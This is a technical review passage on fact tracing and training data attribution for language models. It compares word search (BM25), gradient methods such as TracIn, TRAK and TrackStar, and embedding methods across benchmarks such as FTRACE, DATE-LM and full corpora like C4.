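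Popularity also changes how many correct answers, or labelled proponents, a query has. The number of proponents differs 2.5-fold between facts learned in pretraining and facts learned in fine-tuning, so Akyürek and colleagues warn that comparing scores between the two groups may not be informative. Having more proponents should make it easier to find one. With 300 distractors, a random ranking puts the first proponent at rank 28 on average if there are 10 proponents, and at rank 13 if there are 25.

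The effect on MRR was small. BM25 scored 77.6 on both groups, and the same-answer baseline rose only from 14.5 to 15.8. Recall@10 fell, because its ceiling drops as the number of correct answers grows. BM25's recall@10 was 60.9 for facts learned in fine-tuning and, in the earlier version of the paper, 53.4 for facts learned in pretraining. A benchmark with more famous facts could therefore lower a method's recall@10 without changing its MRR.

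Counting mentions requires access to the training text, which many companies don't publish. *Automatic Question-Answer Generation for Long-Tail Knowledge* (2024) instead uses Wikidata's network of entities to decide which ones are rare. This works for any model, but it can't show how often a fact appeared in a particular model's training text. Counts from different corpora tend to be correlated, though. Kandpal and colleagues compared their counts for the same trivia questions across five corpora and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, with 0.90 for C4 and Wikipedia. Frequency bands based on C4 should therefore also work reasonably well for a test that ranks Wikipedia sentences.

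### Names that give the answer away

A model can also answer correctly without having learned anything about the subject. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) gives the example of two French actors. BERT correctly gave French as the native language of Jean Marais, but it gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, whose surname sounds Italian. BERT seems to have guessed from the names both times.

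To measure how much such guesses help, Poerner and colleagues made a harder version of LAMA called LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names". They applied two filters:

1. They deleted every question whose answer appears inside the subject's name, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". This removed 12% of all questions, and 81% of those about manufacturers.
2. For questions about a person's language, nationality, or place of birth or death, they asked BERT about each part of the name separately, as in "Jean is a common name in the following language". If the correct answer was among BERT's top three, they deleted the question. This removed 58% of the questions about native language and 56% of those about nationality.

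The smaller version of BERT fell from 29.2% correct to 22.3% after the first filter and to 20.2% after both. Poerner and colleagues also tested a version that replaced each entity's name with a vector learned from Wikipedia. Its score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%, which suggests that the remaining questions aren't much harder for a model that can't use the name.

In fact tracing, names that reveal the answer cause problems for the labels as well as the model. String matching will find both "Fiat Multipla" and "Fiat" in any sentence that names the car, including one about its seats. Chang and colleagues' matching rules could therefore label such a sentence as stating who makes the car, if the article's introduction has that triple. This overlap also inflates the count of shared mentions, because every passage that names the car also names the company.

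A method may also be penalized for finding the real source of a guess when a name hints at the answer. Chang and colleagues asked their model where Alemayehu Shumye died, and it correctly answered Addis Ababa. TrackStar's top passage was about Alemayehu G. Mariam, a professor in California who writes about Ethiopia. The second was a one-line comment on a song that contained both "Addis Ababa" and "Alemayehu". Neither mentions Shumye, so both count as wrong. But if the model guessed an Ethiopian city from an Ethiopian first name, it could have learned to do so from passages like these.

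## Why does word matching score so well?

BM25 doesn't use the language model, yet it has had the highest MRR in every FTRACE experiment described so far. This is partly because FTRACE takes its queries and labels from the same triples. T-REx attached each triple to a sentence mostly because its software found names for the subject and the object there. The template puts the subject's name in the query, and Akyürek and colleagues also added the answer to the BM25 query. Searching for both names therefore nearly repeats the procedure that produced the labels.

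A word search like BM25 gains a lot from being given the answer, as the example below shows. Giving it the answer is not unfair in itself, since gradient methods compute their loss on the same answer.

### The words that match

The query about Mishal Husain and its answer together contain the five words "Mishal", "Husain", "works", "for" and "BBC". The table shows which of these words occur in the examples that the three methods retrieved, based on the shortened texts that Akyürek and colleagues print.

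| Retrieved example | Retrieved by | Shared words | Labelled proponent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The *Star Spell* contest | All three | Mishal, Husain, BBC | Yes |
| A man who presents on BBC News | BM25 | works, for, BBC | No |
| The physicist Tasneem Zehra Husain | TracIn | Husain | No |
| A man named Husain, born in Sarawak | TracIn | Husain | No |
| The sitcom *The Vicar of Dibley* | Embeddings | for, BBC | No |

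The *Star Spell* sentence contains neither "works" nor "for", but this lowers its score only slightly because common words have little weight. Matching the names is enough to rank it first.

The word counts invented earlier for Marie Curie also show how much each part of a query contributes to the BM25 score:

| Query | Birth sentence | Nobel sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | 25.3 | 16.1 |
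| Marie Curie was born in | 18.4 | 16.1 |
| The birthplace of Marie Curie is Warsaw | 23.0 | 16.1 |
| The discoverer of polonium was born in the Polish capital | 2.3 | 0 |

Leaving out the answer cuts the birth sentence's lead from 9.2 points to 2.3. Rewording the relation reduces it by only 2.3 points. Replacing the names has a much larger effect, because the birth sentence then ties with every other sentence that contains "born". BM25's score should therefore barely drop on a test that rewords only the relation, but drop sharply on one that changes the names.

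### Rewording the query

Chang and colleagues wrote three templates for each relation and compared the MRR of BM25, Gecko and TrackStar on their Wikipedia sentences:

| Template for place of birth | BM25 | Gecko | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| "… was born in the city of:" | 0.592 | 0.620 | 0.365 |
| "… was born in" | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.331 |
| "The birthplace of … is" | 0.603 | 0.579 | 0.299 |

BM25's score hardly changed across the three templates, which all keep the subject's name. TrackStar's score fell 18% from the first template to the last, so here the gradient method was more sensitive to wording than the word search, possibly because a gradient depends on how the model processes the whole prompt. Chang and colleagues designed the first template, with its colon, to make the model complete the fact instead of continuing the sentence some other way.

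Gecko, a text-search model that doesn't need exact word matches, did about as well as BM25 and beat it with the first template. Text search in general therefore seems to have an advantage on this task, not only methods that count words.

Chang and colleagues call the task "highly lexical", and their labelling rules lean slightly towards shared names. The labels can't be the whole explanation, though. On C4, where an entailment model graded the results instead, BM25 still led TrackStar by 0.687 to 0.338. (The grader's tolerance for near misses may have helped BM25 somewhat.)

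Chen and colleagues found a larger effect of wording when they ran their 100 FTRACE queries through an open-source paraphrasing model and repeated the BM25 search:

| Cutoff | Precision, original | Precision, paraphrased | Recall, original | Recall, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Top 10 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Top 25 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

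FASTTRACK, Chen and colleagues' own method, kept a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.69. BM25's drop is larger than the Curie arithmetic would predict if the paraphrases kept the names unchanged. Chen and colleagues give no examples of the paraphrases, so the model may have altered some names. They also split text only at spaces, so "Husain's" would not match "Husain". If that happened often, a better way of splitting words would remove part of the drop.

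Even after the drop, BM25 was far ahead of TracIn. BM25's top example was correct 62% of the time on the paraphrased queries, while TracIn's was correct only 19% of the time on the original wording. Chen and colleagues don't report TracIn's scores on the paraphrases.

### Passages that contradict the claim

Word matching has another weakness, which FTRACE hardly tests. A passage can share nearly every word with a claim and still contradict it, as with the two VITAMINC passages about a company's monthly visitors. Chen and colleagues built a pool of 10,000 VITAMINC passages and searched for the ones that support each claim:

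| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings (fine-tuned BERT) | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| BM25 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| FASTTRACK | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Adding irrelevant passages until the pool held 100,000 lowered BM25's F1 only from 0.55 to 0.53. This suggests that most of its errors came from passages close to the claim rather than from the amount of text.

The test exposes a fault in BM25 but gives no reason to prefer TDA methods. The embedding method did worse than BM25, and Chen and colleagues left out TracIn because they found it hard to put VITAMINC into the question-and-answer form TracIn needs. FTRACE's sentences come from the introductions of Wikipedia articles, which probably contradict each other much less often, so this weakness rarely lowers BM25's score there.

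### DATE-LM's swapped answers

To avoid the similar wording that they blamed for BM25's lead on FTRACE, Jiao and colleagues built DATE-LM's factual task around false facts that they taught to the models:

1. They took short factual questions from ROME, an earlier project on editing facts inside language models, and picked 20 entities that occur as answers.
2. They set aside 10% of the questions with these answers and kept the other 90% for training.
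3. In half of each entity's training examples, they replaced the answer with a substitute, such as "Google" for "Microsoft" or "guitar" for "piano".
4. They added 3,000 unrelated facts, which brought the training set to 5,473 examples.
5. They fine-tuned three models (Pythia-1B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B) and asked each one the held-out questions five times. A question became a query only if the model gave the substitute every time.

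Training on the false facts changed the models' answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave the substitute on 43.6% of the held-out questions, compared with 1.9% without this training. The effect was weaker in the smaller models, at 9.1% for Pythia-1B and 13.6% for Llama-3.2-1B.

Jiao and colleagues compare the results with those from their subset of FTRACE, which has no swaps. Rep-Sim is an embedding method. Grad Dot and Grad Sim score examples by the dot product and the cosine of gradients, LESS adds a correction for the optimizer, and DataInf and EK-FAC approximate the Hessian. The last two were too expensive to run on the largest model. These are the MRR scores:

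| Method | Pythia-1B, FTRACE | Pythia-1B, swapped | Llama-1B, FTRACE | Llama-1B, swapped | Llama-8B, FTRACE | Llama-8B, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.680 | 0.771 | 0.797 | 0.683 | 0.850 | 0.826 |
| Rep-Sim | 0.231 | 0.790 | 0.547 | 0.758 | 0.500 | 0.965 |
| Grad Dot | 0.111 | 0.768 | 0.032 | 0.786 | 0.010 | 0.303 |
| Grad Sim | 0.350 | 0.836 | 0.265 | 0.839 | 0.465 | 0.970 |
| LESS | 0.273 | 0.772 | 0.317 | 0.807 | 0.010 | 0.991 |
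| DataInf | 0.129 | 0.765 | 0.032 | 0.785 | – | – |
| EK-FAC | 0.197 | 0.766 | 0.083 | 0.881 | – | – |

And these are the scores for Recall@50:

| Method | Pythia-1B, FTRACE | Pythia-1B, swapped | Llama-1B, FTRACE | Llama-1B, swapped | Llama-8B, FTRACE | Llama-8B, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.780 | 0.305 | 0.858 | 0.236 | 0.866 | 0.313 |
| Rep-Sim | 0.120 | 0.376 | 0.450 | 0.552 | 0.370 | 0.625 |
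| Grad Dot | 0.113 | 0.466 | 0.049 | 0.465 | 0.013 | 0.226 |
| Grad Sim | 0.226 | 0.493 | 0.129 | 0.584 | 0.257 | 0.626 |
| LESS | 0.174 | 0.500 | 0.165 | 0.573 | 0.036 | 0.491 |
| DataInf | 0.116 | 0.472 | 0.049 | 0.475 | – | – |
| EK-FAC | 0.132 | 0.465 | 0.087 | 0.485 | – | – |

BM25's scores vary between models because each model has its own set of queries, made up of the answers it learned.

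BM25 clearly loses its lead on recall, where it comes last on both small models and beats only Grad Dot on the large one. The MRR results are less clear. On Pythia-1B, BM25 beats three of the five gradient methods, although Jiao and colleagues write that attribution methods consistently outperform the baselines. Its MRR there is higher with the swaps than on FTRACE, so it lost first place only because other methods improved more. The swaps don't favor gradient methods in particular, since Rep-Sim nearly matches Grad Sim on the largest model.

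BM25's rank also depends on how researchers set it up. *Influcoder* (2026), which trains a small model to imitate gradient rankings, repeats the swapped task on Pythia-1B with the same 5,473 candidates. Its scores for Rep-Sim, Grad Sim, LESS and DataInf match the originals almost exactly, but BM25's recall is 0.349 instead of 0.305, and its MRR is 0.583 instead of 0.771, which would put it last on MRR.

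### What the swap changed

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shared words, because the two settings use different data. More basically, swapping an answer doesn't by itself remove any overlap, because the substitute appears in both the training example and the query. If the training set included the false claim that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada, and the query contained the same claim, BM25 would find the match as easily as before the swap.

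The overlap seems to disappear because the training set doesn't contain the queried fact. In the example Jiao and colleagues give, the training text says that Caciocavallo, a cheese, comes from Canada instead of Italy. The query is about where Pietro Ferrero died, again with Canada in place of Italy. The two texts share only the word "in" and, if the search includes the answer, "Canada".

The labelled proponents for a query are probably all the training examples with the same swap, although *Influcoder* describes them as expressing the queried fact. On Llama-3.1-8B, Grad Sim has an MRR of 0.970 but a Recall@50 of only 0.626. If each query had a single labelled proponent, an MRR that high would require a recall of at least 0.97, so many queries must have several. Labelling by swap would explain this, because about 1,240 training examples have swapped answers, or roughly 60 for each of the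 20 swaps.

If so, the task is to find the examples that taught the model to say "Canada" instead of "Italy". That is a reasonable test of what caused an output, but it differs from finding the passage that states a fact. An example about a different subject can be correct here as long as it has the swapped answer, whereas retrieving examples that matched only the answer lowered TracIn's score on FTRACE. The pool may also contain true statements about Canada, so matching the answer alone is not always enough.

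Sindlinger and colleagues take away BM25's advantage in another way. They score each training sentence against a correct statement and an incorrect one, and rank sentences by the difference. Since BM25 adds up a separate contribution for each query word, everything that the two statements share cancels out:

$$\text{BM25}(z,\text{Curie … Warsaw})-\text{BM25}(z,\text{Curie … Paris})=s(z,\text{Warsaw})-s(z,\text{Paris})$$

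where $s(z,t)$ is the contribution of word $t$. The name "Curie" no longer has any effect, so a sentence about a trade fair in Warsaw can score as high as one about Curie's birth. For a gradient method, the subtraction leaves some information about the subject, because the gradient for "Warsaw" depends on the words before it. In this setting, BM25 fell below the best influence method on facts. The result shows that gradients carry information about the answer in its context, but it comes from a comparison in which BM25 can't use the subject's name.

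### Is it a shortcut or a real defect?

Jiao and colleagues think BM25's lead reflects a flaw in the benchmarks. In *TRAK*, Park and colleagues likewise call their method's low score on FTRACE an artifact of the benchmark. They distinguish *fact tracing*, which looks for a source that supports an output, from *behavior tracing*, which looks for the data that caused it. Their evidence comes from retraining experiments, in which removing the examples TRAK had chosen changed the model much more than removing those BM25 had chosen.

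The opposing view is that the purpose of fact tracing is to find the passage that states a fact, so a method that does this worse than a word search has a real defect. Akyürek and colleagues defend their test this way, arguing that TDA methods are supposed to trace predictions back to training data and should therefore be able to trace facts. They add that their task should be easier than ordinary search because it includes only facts that the model gets right.

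Yu and colleagues accept part of each view. BM25 also did well on their invented facts, and they conclude that gradient methods fail to extract links that are plainly in the text. But they want future datasets in which shared words are not a reliable shortcut. They say nobody can identify why BM25 wins on some benchmarks and loses on DATE-LM, because the benchmarks differ in training text, queries and task all at once.

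BM25 would return the same list for a model that had never trained on any of the passages, so a high score isn't evidence that it finds where a particular model learned something. The gradient methods' low scores are still a weakness, because these methods had access to the same names and answers, and TracIn did best with the embedding layer, where shared words matter most. Someone who just wants a passage that supports a claim is better off with text search.

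The defect is more serious if the model learned the fact from the passage that states it. On FTRACE it probably did, so ranking the labelled sentences below sentences about other people named Husain is hard to defend. The criticism is weaker for the Wikipedia sentences that Chang and colleagues ranked, because their models trained on C4 and may have learned the facts from other text.

Some evidence suggests that gradient methods can match passages that share few words. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) tested this with GPT-2, using rewritten training passages as queries. Two gradient-based methods ranked the original passage very high even when the rewrite had few words in common with it. *Select or Project?* (2026) treats success on this kind of test as necessary for reliable attribution, because a paraphrase should change the model in much the same way as the original. These results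 may not carry over to fact tracing, however, because a whole passage contains far more information than a one-line query, and a Wikipedia sentence that states several facts is not a paraphrase of a template about one of them.

A cleaner test would keep the facts and the task the same and change only the names in the training sentences. FTRACE-Synth comes closer to this than DATE-LM does, because it gives each invented entity several names. On FTRACE-Synth, BM25 scores lower than both TracIn and the embedding method.

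## Do results on a small candidate pool hold on a full training corpus?

All the FTRACE scores from 2022 come from ranking a few hundred examples per query. TracIn took 15 minutes per query on this reduced pool, and at that rate it would take about six weeks per query to rank all 1.56 million training examples. To save time, Akyürek and colleagues shortened the list of candidates and kept the gradients exact. Compressing the gradients would also have saved time, but a low score might then have come from the compression instead of the method.

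### What the pool contains

For each query, the pool combines four sets:

- all labelled proponents
- the 100 examples that BM25 ranks highest
- 100 random examples with the same answer as the query
- 100 random examples from the whole training set

Because the pool includes every proponent, a perfect method can get a perfect score. The BM25 examples add distractors that share words with the query. Akyürek and colleagues added the same-answer examples because they noticed that TDA methods tend to retrieve them. Usually some of BM25's top 100 are labelled proponents, so a query has somewhat fewer than 300 distractors.

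### Why a loss is conclusive and a win is not

Let $D$ be the full training set, $C$ the pool and $P$ the labelled proponents of a query $q$, so that $P\subseteq C\subseteq D$. Let $m$ be the highest score $s$ that a method gives to any labelled proponent. The rank of the first labelled proponent is one plus the number of distractors that score above $m$:

$$r_C=1+|\{z\in C\setminus P: s(z,q)>m\}|,\qquad r_D=1+|\{z\in D\setminus P: s(z,q)>m\}|$$

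Every distractor in the pool is also in the full set, so $r_C\le r_D$ and $1/r_C\ge 1/r_D$. MRR averages these reciprocal ranks over queries, so MRR on the pool is an upper bound on MRR over the full set. The same is true of Recall@10, because extra distractors can push a proponent out of the top ten but never into it. This assumes that an example's score doesn't depend on what else is in the pool.

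BM25's MRR is also nearly the same on the pool as on the full set. If the first labelled proponent is in BM25's top 100, the pool includes every distractor that outranks it, so its rank is the same. If it ranks lower, the pool can overstate its reciprocal rank, but only by about 0.01 (or 0.03, if the 100 examples come from masking about 30 sentences in different ways).

These two results show that BM25 also beats TracIn on the full set. TracIn's best MRR on the pool was 62.4, so it can't score higher than that on the full set, where BM25 still scores about 77.6.

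When a method beats BM25 on the pool, the pool results don't show which of the two would score higher on the full set. The method's MRR on the full set could be anywhere between almost zero and its pool score. This applies to the combination of TracIn and embeddings, which had a slightly higher Recall@10 than BM25, and to TracIn alone, which beat BM25 on the invented facts of FTRACE-Synth. The pool results also don't show whether TracIn or the embedding method is better on the full set, because both pool scores are only upper bounds.

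### How fast a score can fall

Suppose a query has one labelled proponent, and each distractor independently has a 0.1% chance of outranking it. With $n$ distractors and $p=0.001$, the expected reciprocal rank is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^{n+1}}{(n+1)\,p}$$

| Distractors | Expected number that outrank the right passage | Expected reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (the pool) | 0.3 | 0.86 |
| 448,000 (FTRACE's sentences) | 448 | 0.002 |
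| 19.6 million (all T-REx sentences) | 19,600 | 0.00005 |

The method performs excellently on the pool but is useless on the full corpus. To keep a score of 0.86 over 19.6 million sentences, it would have to rank the right passage above all but about one in every 65 million distractors.

Real methods' scores may fall less steeply than this, because their mistakes aren't spread evenly over queries. Two methods could both score 0.40 on the pool but score very differently on the full corpus. If Method A ranks the right passage above everything else for 40% of queries and fails badly on the rest, it still scores about 0.40 on the full corpus. If Method B ranks 0.74% of distractors above the right passage on every query, about 145,000 sentences would come first on the full corpus, and its score would be close to zero.

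The choice of distractors matters as well as their number. The pool contains the incorrect examples that BM25 ranks highest in the full corpus, but not those that TracIn would rank highest. The 100 same-answer examples only partly make up for this, especially for common answers such as "USA".

Yu and colleagues show that a few well-chosen distractors can make TRAK fail. In their smallest setting, they fine-tuned a model on 50 documents, each teaching one invented fact, and TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. They then added 50 documents that imitated the wording of the queries but were about other things, and trained a new model on all 100. TRAK's recall dropped to zero.

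### TRAK on 19.6 million sentences

When Chang and colleagues replicated the small-pool setting, TRAK reached an MRR of 0.401, close to the 0.42 that Park and colleagues reported. Over all 19.6 million T-REx sentences, its MRR was 0.001, equivalent to ranking a correct sentence first for about five of the 5,415 facts.

The larger pool exposed a problem in how TRAK handles confident predictions. Like the method of Yu and colleagues, TRAK uses the gradient of the log-odds, but it then applies a correction factor to convert the result back to the usual loss. The correct factor for a single token is $(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability, but TRAK applies one factor to the whole example, based on the average probability of its tokens.

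Multiplying the whole sentence by a single number doesn't change the relative weights of its tokens, so predictable words, such as "York" after "New", still count as much as surprising ones. Chang and colleagues found that the factor varied only between 0.6 and 1.0 across sentences and had little effect on the results.

When they applied the correction to each token instead, the MRR on the full corpus rose from 0.001 to 0.122:

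| | About 300 distractors | 19.6 million sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correction for each example | 0.401 | 0.001 |
| Correction for each token | Not reported | 0.122 |

The top row shows the effect of the pool, and the right-hand column shows that of the implementation. Without the missing score, we can't tell whether the corrected version also loses most of its accuracy on the larger pool. Normalizing the gradients to unit length helps further, and a nearly equivalent method that does this reached 0.290.

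So the collapse from 0.401 to 0.001 shows that a small pool can hide a serious flaw in an implementation, but not that gradient methods can't work at scale.

This appears to conflict with the results of Yu and colleagues, who improved several methods by using the log-odds gradient for each token and omitting the correction. The conflict may arise because the model predicts different kinds of tokens confidently in different settings. After fine-tuning on a few invented facts, these include the tokens that state the fact, while in ordinary text they are mostly common words and fixed phrases. The normalization, models and tasks also differed, and Yu and colleagues evaluated their change on real facts by retraining, not by ranking against labels. Running their version over the 19.6 million sentences would help to explain the conflict.

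### How TrackStar computes a score

TrackStar, the method that Chang and colleagues developed for large corpora, reduces each text $z$ to a vector $G(z)$ and scores a passage by the cosine between its vector and the query's:

$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P_d\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

The terms apply from right to left.

1. **The gradient, $\nabla L(z)$.** For a passage, this is the sum over all its tokens. For a query, only the tokens of the answer count. TrackStar leaves out the token-embedding layer, which was the layer that worked best for TracIn on FTRACE.
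2. **The optimizer correction, $\sqrt{V}$.** This is the rescaling that also improved TracIn on FTRACE. $V$ is the optimizer's estimate of each parameter's average squared gradient, so dividing by its square root puts all parameters on a similar scale. If one parameter's gradient is typically 10 and another's is 0.1, those typical values both become 1.
3. **The projection, $P_d$.** A random matrix compresses the gradient from about 8 billion numbers to 65,536. Random projections roughly preserve dot products, so two gradients that point in similar directions still do so afterwards.
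4. **The Hessian approximation, $R^{-1/2}$.** The matrix $R$ describes which components of the compressed gradients tend to be large, and which tend to be large together. Multiplying by $R^{-1/2}$ shrinks those components. Both texts receive this correction, so together they provide the $R^{-1}$ that plays the part of $H^{-1}$ in an influence function.

The cosine then removes the effect of overall gradient size.

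The main new element is how TrackStar computes $R$. Earlier methods estimated it from training examples. Chang and colleagues found that this still favored passages that resembled the query's template, such as "is located in the following country:". They therefore mixed in a matrix estimated from the queries themselves:

$$R=\lambda R_{\text{eval}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{train}}$$

Suppose a component that reflects the template has a mean square of 100 across queries and 1 across training passages, while a component that reflects Marie Curie has a mean square of 1 in both. With $\lambda=0.9$, the template component gets a value of 90.1 and the Curie component gets 1. The template then counts for about a ninetieth as much in the dot product, and Curie's weight doesn't change. Chang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ so that the mixture would downweight about 1,000 of the 65,536 components. They used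 0.90 for the T-REx sentences and 0.99 for C4, where longer passages have larger gradients.

### Scores on two full corpora

The table gives results for the same 5,415 facts on both corpora. An entailment model graded the C4 passages. Recall@10 is the share of facts with at least one correct passage in the top ten.

| Method | T-REx MRR | T-REx Recall@10 | C4 MRR | C4 Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
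| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | 0.687 | 0.845 |
| Gecko (text embeddings) | 0.620 | 0.794 | 0.636 | 0.826 |
| TRAK | 0.001 | 0.001 | – | – |
| Dot product | 0.064 | 0.114 | – | – |
| Dot product, optimizer correction | – | – | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| Cosine | 0.266 | 0.358 | – | – |
| Cosine, Hessian approximation | 0.290 | 0.399 | – | – |
| Cosine, optimizer correction | 0.300 | 0.413 | 0.252 | 0.393 |
| Cosine, both corrections | 0.295 | 0.406 | – | – |
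| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.496 | 0.338 | 0.515 |

Once the gradients are normalized, the optimizer correction and the Hessian approximation seem to have much the same effect, since using both is no better than using one. The remaining gain, from 0.295 to 0.365, comes from mixing in the queries' gradients and depends on having many queries with the same templates. Someone with a single question would get something closer to 0.295. That is a loss of about a fifth of the score, though Chang and colleagues describe it as slight.

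In their presentation, Chang and colleagues say that cosine with optimizer correction corresponds to the version of TracIn that Akyürek and colleagues used. That version reached at most 0.624 on the FTRACE pool, compared with 0.300 on the larger pool. BM25 fell from 0.776 to 0.592, so its lead grew from 15 points to 29. The models, layers, facts and labels also changed, so the larger pool may account for only part of the difference. The change is at least in the direction one would expect from a pool without TracIn's own distractors.

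More text doesn't always make the task harder. C4 has about 19 times as many passages as T-REx has sentences, yet BM25's MRR is higher on C4 and TrackStar's is only slightly lower. This is probably because C4 contains far more passages that state each fact, whereas the T-REx key has an average of 2.5 labelled sentences per fact. MRR depends on how many wrong passages outrank the best right one, so extra right passages help to offset extra wrong ones.

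C4 also contains kinds of distractors that Wikipedia lacks. When the model wrongly gave English as the language of *Présent*, one of TrackStar's top passages for that answer was a web page that repeats "Sorry, this entry is only available in English" with slight variations. Chang and colleagues suspect that weak matches add up in repetitive passages because a passage's gradient is a sum over all its tokens. For the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit, the top passage was an apparently unrelated advertisement for a comics podcast.

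The C4 result tests fact tracing more directly, because C4 is the model's entire training corpus. Searching its 365 million passages, TrackStar found a supporting passage in its top ten for 51.5% of facts, compared with 84.5% for BM25. TrackStar's MRR on the T-REx sentences increased with model size and amount of training, so the gap between TrackStar and BM25 may be smaller for models larger than the 8-billion-parameter one tested here.

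### What a full search costs

The compressed gradients for C4 take up 87 terabytes, or about 240 kilobytes per passage, more than a hundred times the size of the average passage's text. Uncompressed, they would need about 12 million terabytes. The largest model's scores were still improving when Chang and colleagues stopped at 65,536 numbers per passage for lack of memory, so the compression probably reduces accuracy somewhat. A full-corpus test thus brings back the uncertainty that Akyürek and colleagues wanted to avoid with their small pool.

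Storage also affects the time per search, so *LoRIF* (2026), which studies ways to store gradients in less space, includes the time to load the data for every training example in its query time.

An alternative is to avoid storing the gradients. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library that can compute each training example's gradient, score it against a fixed list of queries and then discard it. This needs little disk space and no compression, but every new set of queries requires another pass over the corpus. According to Bergson's documentation, TrackStar takes about as much computation as one or two training runs. That is practical for a small model, but for a leading one it would mean repeating the huge amount of computation used in training.

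### Which public corpora could support another test?

Repeating the C4 experiment on another model requires that model's complete training text, which few developers publish. One exception is the Allen Institute for AI, which releases the data for its OLMo models. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built a tool called OLMoTrace to search it. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, linked quiz questions to documents in the training text of nanochat, a family of small open models. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained 12 small models on a version of Wikipedia with marked entities. These resources and the Bergson library cover different parts of what a test would need:

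| Resource | Training text | Training stages | Fact labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoTrace | 4.6 trillion tokens | All | None |
| NanoKnow | 97 million web documents | Pretraining | Links from questions to documents, among BM25's top 100 only |
| LMEnt | 3.6 billion tokens of Wikipedia | Pretraining | Entities, but no relations |
| Bergson | Whatever the user supplies | Any | For a set of invented facts |

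The training text of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model includes 4.575 trillion tokens for pretraining, 34 billion for mid-training (a shorter stage on selected text) and 1.6 billion for post-training (which teaches the model to follow instructions). A model can learn a fact in any of these stages, so a test that covered only pretraining could miss the source. The models that Chang and colleagues trained on C4 had no stages after pretraining. Olmo 3, the next generation, has more text in every stage. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining, 150 billion for mid-training and long texts, and 45 billion for post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the main mid-training set of 100 billion tokens, which includes synthetic mathematics problems.

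OLMoTrace searches the OLMo 2 text with an index called infini-gram, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other, and a binary search finds them in about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion positions. Given a model's answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches that occur word for word in the training text and keeps those with the rarest combinations of words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and orders them by BM25. This took an average of 4.5 seconds for answers of about 458 tokens on a machine without graphics processors.

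This makes searching trillions of tokens practical, but only for exact wording. If a model answers "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", OLMoTrace can't match that phrase to a page calling her "a native of Warsaw". Small changes can break long matches too. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on program code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, but its MRR was 30 to 45 points lower on snippets longer than 15 tokens. Liu and colleagues themselves warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it.

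A fact-tracing test on OLMo would therefore need a set of facts, a search that handles paraphrases, and a way to grade the retrieved passages, such as an entailment model. *InfiniSearch* (2026) presents a 22.4-terabyte index that goes beyond exact matching, and describes infini-gram's public service as the only one of its kind for a corpus of this size. For gradient methods, the main obstacle is storage. TrackStar's index of the OLMo 2 text would take up about 750 terabytes if it needed as much storage per document as its index of C4.

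Researchers who use a ready-made index also have to check that it covers the text their model was trained on. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) searches for the sources of OLMo 2's behavior in an existing index of Dolma v1.7. Liu and colleagues list a different collection, olmo-mix-1124, as the pretraining data of the OLMo 2 model they describe. If the smaller OLMo 2 models were also trained on that collection, the search may miss some of their training text.

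NanoKnow comes closest to an answer key for an entire web corpus. Gu and colleagues used BM25 to search 97 million documents for each of 14,180 questions from two existing collections. They kept the documents in the top 100 that contained the answer, then had a language model check whether the surrounding text answered the question. About 66% of the questions in one collection and 71% in the other had at least one such document.

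The "no answer found" labels seem mostly sound. A nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters answered only 0.8% and 1.5% of those questions correctly, compared with 20% and 11% of the questions with a supporting document. But documents outside BM25's top 100 have no labels, so a gradient method would get no credit for finding one that states the answer. Comparing it with BM25 fairly would also require judging the top results of every other method. At C4's rate, a TrackStar index of this corpus would need about 23 terabytes.

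In LMEnt, Gottesman and colleagues identified entities using Wikipedia's links, an entity-linking program and a program that works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. This lets them distinguish Buffalo the city from Buffalo the football team. When they retrieved passages about an entity this way, at least 97% of the results were correct, even far down the list. When they instead searched for any of the entity's names, ignoring capitalization, the share of correct results fell as low as 27%.

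They also recorded the training step at which each passage appeared and saved the models every 1,000 steps, so a researcher can compare a model's checkpoints from shortly before and after it trained on a given passage. TracIn needs this kind of information, which FTRACE could only approximate with three checkpoints.

LMEnt represents a fact as a pair of entities that a passage mentions together, which amounts to distant supervision with better entity recognition. Turning it into an answer key would require adding Wikidata relations and having people or an entailment model check that each passage states the relation. The best of its models also answered only 7.4% of the questions in one standard test correctly, although it got 66% right when the two entities often appeared together.

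The Bergson library includes the first open-source version of TrackStar. Its *Trackstar* page gives a default of 1,000 reduced components, the same number Chang and colleagues used. Quirke and colleagues also supply a set of invented facts and a program that reports MRR and Recall@k, but they don't supply labels for real facts in a public corpus.

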